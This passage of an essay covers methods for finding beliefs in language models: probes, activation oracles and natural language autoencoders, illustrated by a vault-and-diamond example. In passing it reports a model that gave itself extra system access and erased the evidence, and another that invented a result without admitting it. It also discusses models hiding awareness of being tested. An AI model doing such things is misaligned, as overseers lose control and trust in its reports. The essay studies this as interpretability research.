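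### Moving a probe to another model

Truth probes usually still work after the model they were trained on is trained further. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a probe trained on the base version of a Mistral model was 95.8 per cent accurate on statements about cities in the instruction-trained version, compared with 95.9 per cent for a probe trained on that version. *Social Priors* (2026) tested a probe from one Qwen model on 15 models, most of them fine-tuned from it, and found AUCs between 0.94 and 1. The probe was less useful when false alarms had to be rare. With the false-positive rate at 1 per cent, the median true-positive rate was only 50 per cent.

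Models trained separately usually have different coordinates, as McCann's rotated Pythia models did, so this success may not extend to them. *Rift* (2026) tested a probe for deception, rather than truth, across model families and prompt formats, and the probe's mean AUC was 0.82. But the result was less robust when the texts were matched for length, and it partly reflected the structure of the prompts.

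### Whether the model uses the direction

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can push an activation from "true" towards "false" and see whether the model's choices get worse in the expected way. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then picks the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the representation to choose.

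The test is harder when we don't know what the model is trying to do. True beliefs help both a model that aims to deceive and one that aims to inform, but the two models' outputs will differ.

When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, their model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made it slightly less accurate. So the general direction best met the standard of uniformity but did badly on the standard of use. It may summarise several truth-tracking mechanisms without being part of any of them, in which case it could be useful for monitoring even though it isn't the model's belief.

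### Judging beliefs by behaviour

A rival view, interpretationism, holds that we needn't find an inner representation. Someone has whatever beliefs the best interpretation attributes to them, and the best interpretation is the one that makes most sense of what they do. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended versions that rely on behaviour. David Lewis allowed an interpreter to use all the physical facts about a person, including those about the brain.

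Interpreters need some assumptions about rationality, because almost any behaviour fits almost any belief if the goals are strange enough. A person who walks into the rain may believe it is dry or may want to get wet. Davidson's principle of charity is therefore to assume that a person's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Lewis's version allows for the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training.

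Decision theorists make this precise with bets. Suppose we ask someone for their probability x that the diamond is gone, and pay them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is and 1 − x² dollars if it isn't. Their expected payment is always highest when they answer honestly. For example, if they think the probability is 0.7, they can expect 79 cents by saying 0.7, 75 cents by saying 0.5 and 70 cents by saying 1.

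Herrmann and Levinstein think this won't work for language models, which can't receive payment and may have no stable preferences. They also argued in 2024 that models do too little for us to infer their beliefs from behaviour. That objection is weaker now that models carry out long tasks. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to give itself more access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. An interpretationist can reasonably say that the model believed someone might notice if it left the evidence in place.

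In the vault example, interpretationism is better as an account of what belief is than as a method for finding it. If we could follow every plan, we might see that the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond only because of the picture, and conclude that it believes the diamond is gone. But we can't follow the plans. If we see only the video and charitably assume that the predictor agrees with us about what is in the vault, we will conclude that it believes the diamond is safe, which is the same answer the human simulator gives.

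### Training a network to describe activations

Probes need a separate set of labels for each property. Chalmers would prefer a "thought logger" that lists a system's beliefs and goals as they change, including ones nobody thought to look for. Some recent tools come closer to this by turning activation vectors into ordinary language.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations. The copy receives a prompt with a few placeholder tokens and a question. In an early layer, Karvonen and colleagues add an activation vector v to the vector h at each placeholder, after scaling v to the length of h:

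h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts and predict the words before or after the text that produced an activation. Then they tested it on models it had not seen in training, each with a known secret. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. This is a fair check because the researchers knew the word and the text didn't contain it, but the oracle still missed it most of the time.

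An oracle can also answer questions about belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking one "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" and then repeating the question with the two options reversed, to cancel any bias toward the last option. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may still reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer would then reflect its own judgment of the text instead of the model's, much as the human simulator's answer reflects a person's judgment of the video.

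### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such answers by training two networks together. One turns an activation vector h into a short description, and the other turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training rewards them for making ĥ close to h. The score is

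1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average vector. It is 0 if the second network always guesses the average and 1 if it recovers every vector exactly. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This is like the requirement that a translation between theories should return each formula to where it started. But because the round trip starts and ends with activations, the two networks could succeed by using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reward requires the text to mean what it appears to mean. To discourage this, they start both networks with ordinary summaries of text and penalise the first for drifting too far.

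They also test the descriptions by changing the model's activations. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added vector was large enough, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

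Checking a claim about what the model believes is harder. Descriptions sometimes suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the underlying beliefs unobservable, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. Suspicion appeared in the descriptions more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. We would expect this if the descriptions reflected the model's belief, but also if they reflected how much the text would look like a test to a person.

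### What a good description can get wrong

Recovering the activation doesn't guarantee that every claim in a description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by comparing how well competing descriptions account for an activation. Accurate descriptions did better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but they did better than fluent copies with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time. This is a serious weakness for finding beliefs, because "the diamond is gone" and "the diamond is safe" differ by a single claim.

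*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting the whole range of activations that fit a description, rather than a single one. This method can distinguish two descriptions that lead to the same average vector but allow different ranges. It limited the growth of false claims during training in three families of models.

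Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for verifiably true claims near the end of training, which made the descriptions of activations more accurate. They also devised tests closer to what an investigator needs. In one, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and the model invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest the model represented the result as made up.

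Another test used essays whose writers each had one of nine native languages. For almost every way of asking, Qwen3-8B identified the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. The same was true of the age of bloggers and the period of old books. Bazzani and Mossing take this as evidence that the descriptions bring out knowledge the model can't report. But the network that wrote the descriptions was a trained copy of Qwen3-8B, so it may have added its own guesses.

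Every test score improved over the first 100 training steps, but some then declined, even though the descriptions still got better at recovering the activations. The tools do seem to carry over to lightly fine-tuned versions of a model, for which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in recovery.

### What each criterion would tell us about the vault

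Suppose we understand a small predictor well enough to identify its belief that the diamond is gone, and we want to know whether a large predictor has the same belief. What we can conclude depends on how the two predictors' internal representations match.

If two models predict the same videos in every case we try, we can conclude only that they predict the camera footage equally well in those cases. The larger model might track images rather than diamonds. If their predictions matched for every possible plan, an interpretationist who relies on behaviour would go further and say that the two models have the same beliefs.

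Mutual translation would show that the large predictor encodes what the small one encodes, if the maps are simple. An unrestricted map could compute the diamond's location itself, in which case we would learn nothing about the predictor. Even a simple map would carry over beliefs, but also suppositions and guesses about what people will think, so we couldn't conclude that the large predictor represents the theft as a fact.

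A matching pattern of similarities would show that both predictors separate thefts from other cases, but not what the large one believes about any of them. In a symmetric arrangement, the large predictor's two groups of activation vectors could swap places, so that it got every case wrong, and the distances between the vectors would stay the same.

A match in computational role is the best evidence that the large predictor treats the theft as true. We could copy the relevant activity from a run with a theft into a run without one. If the large predictor then predicted that the scales under the stand would read zero and that the thief would try to sell a diamond, as the small predictor does, it would be using the information as a belief. We would have to choose the kind of map in advance and test enough consequences to rule out the possibility that the large predictor believes only the video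 has changed.

Finally, a match in what the two represent in the world would show that the belief is about the diamond. Chalmers suggests that we can often make do with a description that doesn't depend on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here" for water. In the vault this could be dangerous, because a picture also satisfies "the thing that looks like a diamond on camera". If the camera and the scales agree only because there is a diamond, its presence may be a natural latent, which a good enough predictor has to determine. That still wouldn't tell us which part of the model's activity represents it. To find out, we could stage thefts that fool the camera and see whether a candidate pattern follows the diamond or the picture, but we could only test tricks we know how to perform.
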